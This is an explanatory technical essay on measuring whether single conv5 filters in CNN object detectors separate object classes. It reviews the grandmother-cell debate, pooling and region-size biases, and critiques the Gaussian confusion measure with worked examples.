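# Measuring whether single convolutional filters separate object classes: selectivity scores for conv5 features in object detectors

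## Background: object detectors, conv5 filters and the question of class-specific filters

A class selectivity score measures how well the output of one filter in a neural network separates one kind of object, such as dogs, from all the others. Between 2014 and 2018, computer-vision researchers computed such scores for object detectors, programs that take a photograph and return rectangles with labels such as "dog" or "car". They wanted to know whether a detector recognises dogs through one part of the network that responds to little else, or through many parts, each of which carries little information alone. Those detectors are now of historical interest, but researchers still ask the same question about newer networks.

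### Filters, feature maps and conv5

The detectors are convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. A layer works by applying filters, which are small grids of numbers (weights) learned in training. The program places a filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It then shifts the filter by a step and repeats. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map, which shows how strongly each part of the image matches the filter's pattern. A rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), then replaces each value *x* in the map with max(*x*, 0), so sums of −1.3, 0.4 and 2.1 become 0, 0.4 and 2.1. A filter "fires" where its value is above zero, or above a higher threshold that the experimenter chooses.

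Filters in the first layer work directly on pixels. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes them as capturing oriented edges and colour contrasts. Each later layer takes all the feature maps from the previous layer as input, so its filters combine earlier patterns into larger ones. Between some layers, the network shrinks the maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block.

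Conv5 is the fifth and last convolutional layer in the network that Girshick and colleagues used. By the end of conv5, an input of 227 × 227 pixels has been reduced to a 6 × 6 grid, with 256 filter values at each position. Each position depends on a patch of up to 195 × 195 pixels, so a conv5 filter can respond to something as large as a face or a wheel, which a first-layer filter cannot. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) found that only about 27% of conv5 values were above zero.

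### From an image region to a class score

Girshick and colleagues introduced the detector R-CNN ("Regions with CNN features"). It starts with selective search, an algorithm that proposes about 2,000 rectangles per image without regard to class. The program stretches each rectangle, plus a small margin, to 227 × 227 pixels. Five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the stretched region into 4,096 numbers. For each class, a linear classifier (a support vector machine) scores the region by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. When overlapping rectangles score high for the same class, the program keeps only the highest-scoring one.

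Labelled detection data were scarce, so Girshick and colleagues first trained the network to sort the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Only then did they continue training on detection data, a step that practitioners call fine-tuning. The conv5 filters seem to owe most of their form to the first stage. When Girshick and colleagues built detectors directly on the pooled conv5 output, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44.2% to 47.3%. On the last fully connected layer it raised accuracy from 44.7% to 54.2%. (The measure is mean average precision, or mAP, which rewards a detector for ranking true objects above false ones, averaged over classes.)

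R-CNN is slow because it runs the whole network once for every rectangle. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) processes the whole photograph once, up to conv5. A pooling step then takes each region's portion of the feature maps and reduces it to a fixed size. Fully connected layers use the result to compute a probability for each class, plus one for "background", and corrections to the rectangle's edges. With the smallest network tested, the time per image fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.10, and mAP fell by 1.4 points. In both designs, everything the classifier receives about a region has passed through the conv5 filters, so conv5 is a natural place to look for class-specific filters.

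The standard benchmark was PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which human annotators drew a box around each object from twenty classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, bus, car, cat, chair, cow, dining table, dog, horse, motorbike, person, potted plant, sheep, sofa, train and television. The 2007 edition has about 5,000 training images, with some 13,000 boxes, and another 5,000 test images. These ground-truth boxes are as important for studying filters as for training, because they let an experimenter record how a filter responds to a region known to contain, for example, a cat, with less interference from the background than in a whole photograph.

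Two networks recur in the experiments.

| | CaffeNet | VGG_M_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in conv1 to conv5 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | 96, 256, 512, 512, 512 |
| Size of last hidden layer | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| mAP of Fast R-CNN on VOC 2007 | 57.1% | 59.2% |

Girshick describes CaffeNet as "essentially AlexNet", the network that revived interest in convolutional methods in 2012. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues introduced VGG_M_1024 in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014). They trained a medium-sized network and then made variants with a smaller last hidden layer, keeping the convolutional layers unchanged. The "1024" is the size of that hidden layer, not the number of conv5 filters.

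Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, compared the filters of the two networks and wrongly attributed VGG_M_1024's advantage to its being "deeper". Both networks have five convolutional layers, and Girshick correctly describes VGG_M_1024 as having the same depth but greater width. Depth therefore cannot explain any difference between their conv5 filters, which must come from width or some other detail of design or training.

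### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

The idea that a single unit can be specific to one class comes from neuroscience. In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski predicted that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, single cells that respond to complex stimuli such as faces or hands. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) recounts that Jerry Lettvin introduced the better-known name, "grandmother cell", in 1969. Such a cell would respond to the sight of one's grandmother and to nothing else. For a long time neuroscientists used the phrase mostly in jokes, and textbooks used it as a foil for the rival view, ensemble coding, in which a pattern of activity across many neurons represents the grandmother and other patterns across the same neurons represent other people.

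Recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes later gave the idea some support. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but it did respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. In a detector, the first would count as a miss and the second as a false alarm. Neuroscientists still disagree about how to interpret such cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell idea as an instructive failure, while Roy (2020), in a commentary on her article, denies that it failed.

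The disagreement is easier to test in an artificial network, because the experimenter can record every filter's response to every image. In Agrawal and colleagues' strict version of the hypothesis, a grandmother-cell-like filter for cats fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. If conv5 contains such a filter, one could recognise cats by setting a threshold on its response and discarding the other 255 filters.

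Under a distributed code, a classifier that combines many filters separates a class from the others well, but no threshold on a single filter does. For example, suppose that filter A fires on cats and horses, filter B fires on cats and birds, and neither fires on cows. With equal numbers of all four animals, half of the images that activate A are not cats, and the same is true of B. But cats are the only animals that activate both filters, so the sum of the two outputs identifies them perfectly.

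Computer vision had precedents for both arrangements before researchers asked about conv5. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the older "bag of words" methods described an image by many small local features, each useless for recognition on its own. Other researchers searched for "mid-level patches", templates each meant to pick out one kind of object. A network could also fall between the two, with a dedicated filter for some classes and a distributed code for the rest, or with a filter that fires on every dog but also on most cats.

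The strict definition has two conditions, and writers do not always require both. Xu and colleagues call features or groups of features "GMC-like" (for grandmother cell) if they respond solely to one class. Read literally, this would include a filter that fires on a tenth of all dogs and never on anything else. Agrawal and colleagues would reject that filter because it misses most dogs.

### The first readings of single units

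In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) made a widely cited claim to have found a class-specific unit. Their network was a large autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input, and was neither a detector nor convolutional. They trained it on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then tested whether any single unit could tell faces from other things. The test set held 13,026 faces among 37,000 images. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the best accuracy.

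The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, the share of images without a face. The best unit in a simpler, one-layer network reached 71%, and the best of 100,000 linear filters, each a patch sampled from the training images, reached 74%. When Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The original accuracy therefore depended on the faces in the training data, even though they were unlabelled.

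The cat unit was weaker. Le and colleagues give its accuracy as 74.8% in their text and 74.6% in one of their tables, compared with the same 64.8% for a constant answer and 67.2% or 67.8% for the best linear filter. An accuracy of 74.8% on their 28,409 cat-test images means about 7,200 errors. The set held 10,000 cats, so a unit could reach this accuracy while missing most of them. For faces, the same calculation gives about 6,800 errors against 13,026 faces. Le and colleagues also published histograms of the responses, in which faces tend to fall above zero and other images below it, so the face unit did separate faces from other images, though imperfectly. They chose both the unit and the threshold on the test images, which inflates the accuracy, but the linear filters benefited from the same selection.

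These figures show that training without labels can produce units with a marked preference for faces or cats, but the units are far from responding to "all cats and nothing else". Each unit in this network also has its own weights for its own place in the image, whereas a conv5 filter applies the same weights everywhere.

Girshick and colleagues examined this question in object detectors with a method that needs no labels. They took one unit of pool5, the max-pooled output of conv5, and treated it as an object detector in its own right. A unit is one filter at one position of the 6 × 6 grid. They computed the unit's response to about 10 million held-out region proposals, sorted the proposals from highest to lowest response, removed near-duplicates and displayed the top 16.

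Girshick and colleagues showed the results for six units in the main text, chosen as a representative sample. One unit responded most strongly to people, another to text, and others to red blobs, shiny reflections, or triangular structures with windows. The sixth responded most strongly to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They concluded that the network appears to combine a small number of class-tuned features with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material.

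That conclusion may well be right, but sixteen images out of 10 million are weak evidence for it. Agrawal and colleagues, two of whom had worked on R-CNN, explained the problem with an example. If the ten images that activate a filter most are all cats, we still don't know how the filter responds to other cats. In a test set with 300 cats, two filters could each rank ten cats highest. The first might rank the other 290 cats directly below, while the second responds only to cats that face the camera and ranks the rest among sofas and sheep. The top ten images could be identical for both filters, but only the first filter would be a grandmother cell.

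The unit with dog faces and dot arrays at the top of its ranking is clearly not a pure dog detector, because dots activate it as strongly as dogs do. A display of top-ranked regions can therefore count against a filter, but it can't establish that the filter is class-specific, because that claim concerns the whole ranking and the display covers only its extreme end. Agrawal and colleagues therefore asked for both high precision and high recall. For a cat filter, high precision means that most of the regions above a threshold are cats, and high recall means that most of the cats are above it. They measured both together with average precision, a single number computed from the filter's complete ranking.

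Xu and colleagues added the practical objection that someone has to look at the pictures, and the nine top images for each of CaffeNet's 256 conv5 filters already total 2,304. To show what the pictures leave out, they also plotted the distributions of a filter's responses to one class and to everything else. For conv5 filter 142, whose top nine images are all dogs, the curves for dogs and for everything else hardly overlap. For another filter, the curves for dining tables and for everything else overlap heavily, and none of the top nine images is a dining table.

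Curves of this kind use every test region, and a program can compute a score from them without anyone looking at an image. Xu and colleagues ask a question that such scores can be used to answer. They reduce each region to one number per filter, 256 in all for CaffeNet, and ask whether any one of those numbers, or a small group of them, separates one class from the rest.

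## From an object region to one number per filter

Xu and colleagues took their numbers from Fast R-CNN, so the measurement begins with a whole photograph. In Girshick's standard setting, the program enlarges the photograph until its shorter side is 600 pixels. Each of CaffeNet's 256 conv5 feature maps then covers the entire photograph, and the positions in a map are called cells.

The next step is to find the cells that belong to an object's box. He, Zhang and colleagues give a rule for this in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014). A box with its left edge at pixel *a* and its right edge at pixel *b* covers cells ⌊*a*/*S*⌋ + 1 to ⌈*b*/*S*⌉ − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *S* is the stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, which is 16 at conv5 in one of their networks. With that stride, a box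 from pixel 100 to pixel 170 covers cells 7 to 10, and one from pixel 100 to pixel 420 covers cells 7 to 26.

Suppose that one filter has the following values after the rectifier, and that the box around a dog covers columns 2 to 5.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
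| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The largest value inside the box is 3.2, which is the filter's pooled response to this dog. The 1.9 in column 6 lies outside the box and has no effect.

Fast R-CNN keeps more than one number per filter. Its region-pooling layer divides the box into a grid of *H* × *W* sub-windows and takes the maximum of each, so a 2 × 2 grid would reduce the dog to 2.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 3.2. Girshick chose *H* and *W* to fit the first fully connected layer (7 × 7 for his largest network). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the shape of the layer's output as *n* × *c* × *H* × *W*, for *n* regions and *c* filters. Xu and colleagues cut the network off at this layer and read one maximum per filter, which is the same as setting *H* and *W* to 1. This gives a table with one row per region, 256 columns, and a class label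 for each row. A single-filter score uses one column and the labels.

### Warped regions and regions of varying size

Agrawal and colleagues also got 256 numbers per region, but they used R-CNN, which warps every region to a fixed size before the convolutional layers. Girshick and colleagues included a 16-pixel margin of surrounding image on each side of the 227 × 227 input, so the object's box fills 195 × 195 pixels and about a quarter of the input area comes from outside it. In a pilot experiment, warping with this margin gave an mAP 3 to 5 points higher than the alternatives, such as keeping the region's proportions.

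Warping distorts shapes. A bottle in a box 50 pixels wide and 150 high becomes 3.9 times as wide but only 1.3 times as high. But warping also gives every region the same 6 × 6 grid, so the maximum is always taken over 36 cells.

Fast R-CNN does not distort an object's shape, but the number of cells the object covers depends on the size of its box. Girshick gives the average PASCAL image as 384 × 473 pixels, which Fast R-CNN enlarges about 1.6 times, so neighboring cells are roughly 10 pixels apart in the original image. In an image of that size, an object about 40 pixels square covers some 16 cells, and one about 200 pixels square covers some 400.

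The two detectors also treat scale differently. R-CNN enlarges a distant dog to the size of a near one, whereas Fast R-CNN has to learn from its training data that both are dogs. It seems to learn this fairly well, since mAP rose by only 1.3 and 1.5 points when Girshick ran the two smaller networks at five image sizes instead of one. But those figures are for whole detectors, and a single filter could still respond only to dogs of a certain size while other filters respond to dogs of other sizes.

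### What the maximum discards

A single maximum doesn't show where in the region the filter fired, or in how many cells. Agrawal and colleagues measured how losing position affects performance. They trained linear classifiers on the full conv5 output of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, and then on altered versions of it. One version kept only each filter's maximum. Another replaced every value above zero with 1, which preserved where each filter fired but not how strongly. For classification, they also shuffled the positions at random, differently for each image.

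| Conv5 output given to the classifier | Classification (mAP) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.6 | 47.6 |
| One maximum per filter | 62.5 | 25.4 |
| On/off values with positions kept | 60.8 | 45.7 |
| Positions shuffled | 59.5 | – |

Classification here means deciding whether an object, such as a dog, appears anywhere in a photograph. Taking the maximum lowered the score on that task by 3.1 points, and on the much larger ImageNet validation set accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 41.5%. In detection, where the program must also place a rectangle around the dog, mAP fell by almost half.

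For example, in the small feature map above, a box that covers only column 4 has the same pooled response, 3.2, as a box that covers the whole map. If the 3.2 comes from a dog's face, the maximum is the same for a well-placed box, a box that contains only the head, and a box that contains the dog and half the garden.

Agrawal and colleagues justified using the maximum in their search for grandmother cells on the grounds that it reduces performance only slightly, but this is true only of classification. In that search, human annotators had already drawn the boxes, so the only open question was which class each box contained. The classification figure is therefore more relevant than the detection figure, although it comes from whole photographs rather than boxes. A score computed from pooled responses can give some information about how a filter separates classes, but none about how it helps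 locate objects.

Agrawal and colleagues call the loss from the on/off version negligible, which fits detection (1.9 points) better than classification (4.8 points, more than the loss from taking the maximum). More importantly, the on/off version kept all 36 positions. They did not report what happens when a classifier loses both position and strength, but the loss would probably be much larger. Only 27.7% of conv5 values are above zero, but if the 36 cells in a region were independent, more than 99.99% of regions would contain at least one such value and count as "on". The true share must be lower, because real cells are not independent and some filters stay at zero across a whole region. Still, a pooled response usually needs a threshold well above zero before "fires" is informative.

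(The 27.7% also refers to conv5 after its final max-pooling step. Because a pooled value is zero only when all the values beneath it are zero, the maps that Fast R-CNN pools from are probably sparser.)

### How region size leaks into the response

The maximum over a large region is never lower than the maximum over a smaller region inside it. More cells mean more chances of a high value, even if the filter has no preference for what the region contains.

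If a filter exceeds some threshold in 0.5% of cells by chance, independently in each cell, the probability that at least one of *P* cells exceeds the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*P*. This is 7.7% for a region of 16 cells and 86.5% for a region of 400. If buses tend to fill 400 cells and bottles 16, the filter will look like a fairly good bus detector, although it responds to both in the same way.

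The effect can reverse a real preference. Suppose the filter fires in 1% of the cells on bottles and 0.5% of the cells on buses. Although it fires twice as often per cell on bottles, its pooled response exceeds the threshold for only 14.9% of the bottles, compared with 86.5% of the buses.

Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, derived the same formula for a simpler case, in which regions of both classes have the same number of cells. If a feature is active in a share α₁ of the cells for one class and α₂ for the other, the difference between the two pooled firing rates is

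φ(*P*) = |(1 − α₂)^*P* − (1 − α₁)^*P*|.

This difference grows with *P* up to a peak and then shrinks towards zero, because the feature fires somewhere in a large enough region whatever the class. With α₁ = 1% and α₂ = 0.5%, the peak comes at about 138 cells, where the feature fires on 75.0% of one class and 49.9% of the other. At 16 cells the rates are 14.9% and 7.7%, and at 400 cells they are 98.2% and 86.5%. So a filter with the same preference separates medium-sized objects better than small or large ones. The peak occurs at larger regions for rarer features.

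The problem also arises without thresholds. Boureau and colleagues modelled continuous-valued features with an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The expected maximum of *P* independent cells is then the average cell value multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*P*, which is 3.4 for 16 cells and 6.6 for 400. A filter with no preference would therefore have a mean pooled response almost twice as high for the class with the larger boxes, which would affect any score that compares means.

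The independence assumption is false for images, as Boureau and colleagues acknowledge, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. Correlation weakens the size effect but doesn't remove it. If, in an extreme case, the cells fired together in 4 × 4 blocks, a 16-cell region would contain one independent block and a 400-cell region would contain 25, giving firing rates of 0.5% and 11.8%. Both rates are far lower than before, but the larger region still fires more than twenty times as often.

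Region size can therefore bias scores computed from Fast R-CNN, including those of Xu and colleagues, who describe no correction for it. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this bias because they use 36 cells for every region. One possible check for Fast R-CNN is to compute the same score using box area in place of the filter's response. If a filter does no better than box area, its score is not evidence that the filter itself is selective. Another check is to compare only boxes of similar size.

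A third remedy follows from Boureau and colleagues' own work. To reduce noise, they replaced the actual maximum with 1 − (1 − α)^*P*, where α is the measured share of active positions in an image and *P* is a number they chose. With 256 local features, setting *P* = 256 raised accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories, from 30.4% to 42.0%. Because *P* no longer depends on the image, the same formula would let an experimenter compare small and large boxes on equal terms.

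### Boxes, proposals or whole photographs

The pooled response also depends on which regions the experimenter chooses to test. Agrawal and colleagues used ground-truth boxes to limit the influence of the background, and Xu and colleagues also start from regions that contain an object. But every region in such a test contains one of the twenty PASCAL classes, and no box is labelled "bark", so a filter that fires on all dogs and on all tree bark would look like a pure dog filter.

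Region proposals would expose that filter, since most of them contain background or fragments of objects. They are also what a detector has to process in practice. But proposals have no labels, so the experimenter must decide how much a region has to overlap a dog to count as "dog". The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover.

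When Girshick and colleagues trained their detector's final classifiers, they counted a proposal as a negative example if its IoU with every object of the class was below 0.3. Raising that limit to 0.5 reduced mAP by 5 points, and lowering it to 0 reduced mAP by 4. Proposals also overlap heavily. For fine-tuning, Girshick and colleagues counted every proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5 as a positive example, which gave them about thirty times as many positives as ground-truth boxes. A selectivity score computed over such proposals would count the same dog many times, inflating the score of a filter that responded well to that dog.

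Whole photographs need no boxes, but they often contain several objects, and the maximum may come from any of them or from the background. Xu and colleagues used whole photographs to show each filter's top nine images, and object regions for the response curves beside them. The images and curves therefore come from different measurements, and a photograph of a dog can reach the top nine because of something next to the dog.

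Even with a tight box, background can affect the values of the cells inside it. A cell's receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect its value, is about 160 pixels wide at conv5 in CaffeNet, and the last pooling step widens it to 195. In Fast R-CNN, the 70-pixel box from the earlier example is less than half as wide as the conv5 receptive field, so most of the pixels that can influence its cells lie outside the box. Girshick notes that the receptive field of a region often spans the entire image. R-CNN reduces the influence of background by cropping first, which removes everything beyond the 16-pixel margin, but the corners of the rectangle still contain background.

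In practice, distant pixels affect a unit less than these figures suggest. According to *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (2016), Zhou and colleagues found that the area that actually affects a unit is much smaller than the theoretical receptive field, especially in higher layers. That smaller area can still include a lot of background, and Xu and colleagues found conv5 filters that respond to the blue or grey behind aeroplanes.

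Girshick and colleagues removed the surroundings more directly when they adapted R-CNN to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Before running the network, they replaced everything outside the object's outline with the average training colour. With features from the first fully connected layer, accuracy was 43.7% with the background removed, 43.0% with it left in, and 47.9% when the classifier received both versions, so the surroundings evidently added information. Applying the same masking before reading conv5 would show how much of a filter's response to aeroplane boxes comes from the aeroplane rather than the sky.

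## The Gaussian confusion measure for one filter

Xu and colleagues proposed the Gaussian confusion measure (GCM) to score how well a single filter separates one class, such as dogs, from everything else. It combines the errors the filter would make as a yes-or-no dog detector with how strongly it responds to dogs on average. Selective filters are supposed to score near 0.

### Two distributions and a threshold

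The calculation starts by splitting the filter's responses into two groups, one for regions that contain a dog and one for all other regions. Xu and colleagues write *m*₀ and *σ*₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the responses to dogs, and *m*₁ and *σ*₁ for those of the other responses. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. Statisticians usually reserve the subscript 0 for the case where there is nothing to detect, so the notation is the reverse of what many readers will expect.)

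The dog and dining-table curves described earlier come from Gaussian confusion plots, which show response size on the horizontal axis and relative frequency on the vertical axis. Each curve's height is scaled to the size of its own group, so a class with 200 regions produces a curve as large as one with 5,000.

Xu and colleagues then treat both distributions as Gaussian, which means bell-shaped and fully described by a mean and a standard deviation. They place a threshold *t* halfway between the two means:

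*t* = (*m*₀ + *m*₁) / 2.

A response above *t* counts as "dog". The filter can make two kinds of error: it can miss a dog, or it can accept something else as a dog. The decision error *Q* is the sum of the two error rates:

*Q* = Φ((*t* − *m*₀)/*σ*₀) + 1 − Φ((*t* − *m*₁)/*σ*₁),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

Consider a made-up filter whose threshold is (12 + 4)/2 = 8.

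| | Dogs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response | 12 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 3 |
| Distance from mean to threshold, in standard deviations | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share on the wrong side of the threshold | 15.9% | 9.1% |

The filter misses 15.9% of dogs and accepts 9.1% of everything else, so *Q* = 0.159 + 0.091 = 0.25. A perfect filter has *Q* = 0. If the two means are equal, half of each group falls on the wrong side and *Q* = 1.

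### From the decision error to the GCM

The experimenter repeats this for each of the twenty classes and assigns the filter to the class with the lowest *Q*. Choosing the lowest of twenty values makes a useless filter look slightly selective. If a filter's responses were pure noise and each class had 200 regions, the lowest *Q* would typically be about 0.95 instead of 1.

The last step brings in the mean response:

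GCM = (*Q* / average *Q* in the layer) ÷ (*m*₀ / average *m*₀ in the layer).

Suppose dogs give the example filter its lowest *Q*, and the layer averages are 0.75 for *Q* and 6 for *m*₀. The filter's normalised error is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 and its normalised mean is 12/6 = 2, so its GCM is 0.33/2 = 0.17. A filter with average error and an average mean scores 1.

The formula doesn't specify whether the averages use each filter's own best class or one class, such as dogs, for every filter in the layer. If they use each filter's best class, the averages are the same for all filters, and the GCM is *Q*/*m*₀ multiplied by a constant (8 in the example). If they use one class, the constant changes from class to class, so a dog filter and a car filter with identical *Q* and *m*₀ could receive different scores.

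Xu and colleagues divide by the mean on the intuition that a grandmother-cell-like filter responds more strongly on average, because objects of the same class resemble one another. But *Q* already depends on how far the mean response to dogs, *m*₀, lies from the mean for everything else. Dividing by *m*₀ counts it again, without comparing it to the responses to other classes. As a result, a filter with *Q* = 0.5 and a mean of 24 gets the same GCM as the example filter, although it makes twice as many errors.

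### What the decision error measures

*Q* is always 1 minus the informedness at the same threshold. Informedness, which Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, is recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of other regions below the threshold. The example filter has a recall of 84.1% and a specificity of 90.9%, so its informedness is 0.75 and its *Q* is 0.25.

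Because the threshold is halfway between the means, the formula for *Q* can also be written as

*Q* = Φ(−(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/2*σ*₀) + Φ(−(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/2*σ*₁).

*Q* depends only on the gap between the means relative to each group's spread. If both groups have the same standard deviation *σ*, the formula reduces to *Q* = 2Φ(−*d*′/2), where *d*′ ("d-prime") is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*σ*. Psychologists use *d*′ to measure how well an observer tells a signal from noise.

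| *d*′ | *Q* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.05 |

When the two curves in the Gaussian confusion plot have equal spreads, *Q* also equals the area they share. For example, if the overlap is a third of each curve's area, *Q* is about 0.33.

*Q* does not depend on how common the class is. This helps when comparing a sheep filter with a person filter, since people appear far more often in PASCAL, but it can make a filter for a rare class look better than it would be in use. Gale and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and analysed the 721,536 it classified correctly. For each unit, they searched for the class and threshold with the highest informedness. The best unit in their sample reached 0.91 for Monarch butterflies, which corresponds to a *Q* of only 0.09. Yet nearly all the photographs above the threshold showed something else, because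 Monarch butterflies were rare in the dataset.

Gale and colleagues say that more than 99% of the images above that threshold are not of Monarch butterflies, which is slightly too high to fit their other figures. An informedness of 0.91 allows a false-positive rate of at most 9%, or about 65,000 images. Since the set contains 1,241 Monarch butterflies, other images could make up at most 98% of those above the threshold. Even at 98%, nobody could use the unit alone to find butterflies.

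*Q* does not depend on how frequent the class is, but it does depend on the mix of other classes. It also gives a poor score to an informative filter that responds more weakly to the class than to other classes. Suppose the example filter's numbers are swapped, so that it responds to people with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, and to every other class with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. For people, *Q* is then 1.75, far worse than chance, because the rule classifies responses above the threshold as people, and nearly all responses to people are below it. Reversing the rule would reduce the error to 0.25.

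Such a filter is not grandmother-cell-like, since it fires on everything except people. But it separates people from other classes as well as the example filter separates dogs, and a later layer could use it by giving it a negative weight. The GCM would not detect this, because the class with the lowest *Q* would not be "person". For any other class, such as buses, *Q* would be 0.73 if people made up 40% of the regions outside that class and 0.93 if they made up 10%, even though the filter would respond to that class in the same way in both cases.

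### The Gaussian assumption

The values Xu and colleagues use in these formulas cannot be strictly Gaussian, because rectified responses are never negative. In the example, 9.1% of the fitted curve for non-dogs lies below zero. Many real responses may be exactly zero. Taking a maximum over many cells also tends to produce a long upper tail, and the "everything else" group mixes nineteen classes, some of which may activate the filter much more strongly than others.

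A unit that Gale and colleagues studied in AlexNet's first fully connected layer shows how far responses can depart from a Gaussian distribution. The unit responds more strongly to Monarch butterflies than to most other images. Its response was zero for 596,734 photographs, more than four-fifths of the total. These included 72 of the Monarch photographs, 5.8% of the class, even though the average response to the class was 39 and the highest was 95. A pooled conv5 response should be zero less often, but it also comes from a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero.

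Xu and colleagues state that a Gaussian approximates each filter's responses well, and that they checked this with "Gaussian tests" on responses from PASCAL. Their article doesn't name the tests or give the results. Such tests also need careful interpretation, because a small sample can pass even if it is far from Gaussian, and a large one can fail because of a trivial departure.

If the Gaussian assumption fails, *Q* can be far from the true error. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality uses only a distribution's mean and standard deviation to limit how much of it can lie beyond a given point. For the example filter, it allows a miss rate between 0 and 50% and a false-positive rate between 0 and 36%. The true error, which is their sum, could therefore be as low as 0 or as high as 0.86, and the formula would still return 0.25. Real filters are unlikely to reach either extreme, but the two means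 and two standard deviations don't rule them out.

The experimenter can easily fix this by counting how many dog regions fall below the threshold and how many other regions fall above it, since the response to every region is already available. These counts give the actual error rates on the test set without assuming a shape for the distributions.

### The midpoint threshold

The best threshold is midway between the means if the two groups are Gaussian with equal spreads. If the spreads differ, the best threshold is where the two curves cross, which is closer to the mean of the narrower group. For the example filter, the curves cross at 7.85 instead of 8, but *Q* is still 0.25 to two decimal places.

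The difference is larger for a filter whose response is consistently low on most regions but varies widely on its own class. Suppose the means are still 12 and 4, but the standard deviations are 6 for dogs and 1 for everything else. At the midpoint of 8, the filter misses 25.2% of dogs and makes almost no false positives, so *Q* is again 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 6.1 reduces misses to 16.4% and raises false positives to only 1.7%, which gives a *Q* of 0.18. The midpoint rule ranks this filter equal to the example filter, even though it separates dogs more cleanly at a better threshold.

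A selective filter could easily have this pattern, since most regions in the test belong to classes it ignores, while dogs vary in pose, size and visibility. Gale and colleagues avoid the problem by searching over thresholds. This slightly inflates the score, as does Le and colleagues' search for the best threshold, but an experimenter can remove that bias by choosing the threshold on one half of the images and measuring the error on the other.

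### Rescaling a filter

A more basic problem comes from dividing by the mean response. Suppose we double all the weights and the bias of one conv5 filter in CaffeNet. The filter's responses double, and they stay doubled after the rectifier, since max(2*x*, 0) = 2 × max(*x*, 0), and after max pooling. If we also halve every weight that the next layer applies to this filter, the two changes cancel, and the detector gives exactly the same output for every image.

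This works because nothing between conv5 and the next layer depends on how large one filter's response is relative to the others. Agrawal and colleagues describe the network's first two layers as ending in local response normalisation, which adjusts each filter's response according to those of nearby filters, but the fifth layer has only convolution, a rectifier and max pooling.

Doubling the filter's responses also doubles both means, both standard deviations and the threshold, so *Q* stays at 0.25. But the mean response to dogs rises from 12 to 24, and the GCM falls from 0.167 to 0.084. It doesn't fall by exactly half because the filter is one of the 256 in the layer average, which therefore rises slightly too. Scaling the responses up further would lower the GCM further.

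| Filter's weights and constant multiplied by | *Q* | GCM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The same filter can look worse than average or almost perfect in networks that behave identically. So the GCM depends on an arbitrary choice of units as well as on how well a filter separates classes.

Training doesn't pick those units at random, and a filter with large responses may matter more to the network. How much it matters also depends on the weights that the next layer gives it. Xu and colleagues describe a conv5 filter, number 35, whose output has almost no effect on the network because the next layer's weights on it are negligible. An experimenter who wants to reward influence could multiply the mean response by the size of those weights. Doubling the filter and halving the weights would then leave the score almost unchanged,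 apart from any shift in the layer averages.

There is also little reason to reward a high mean response. In Agrawal and colleagues' test with on/off values, detection accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. When Xu and colleagues introduce their score for groups of filters, they cite the success of networks with binary values as evidence that most filters act like on/off switches. If that is right, how far a response exceeds the threshold should matter little.

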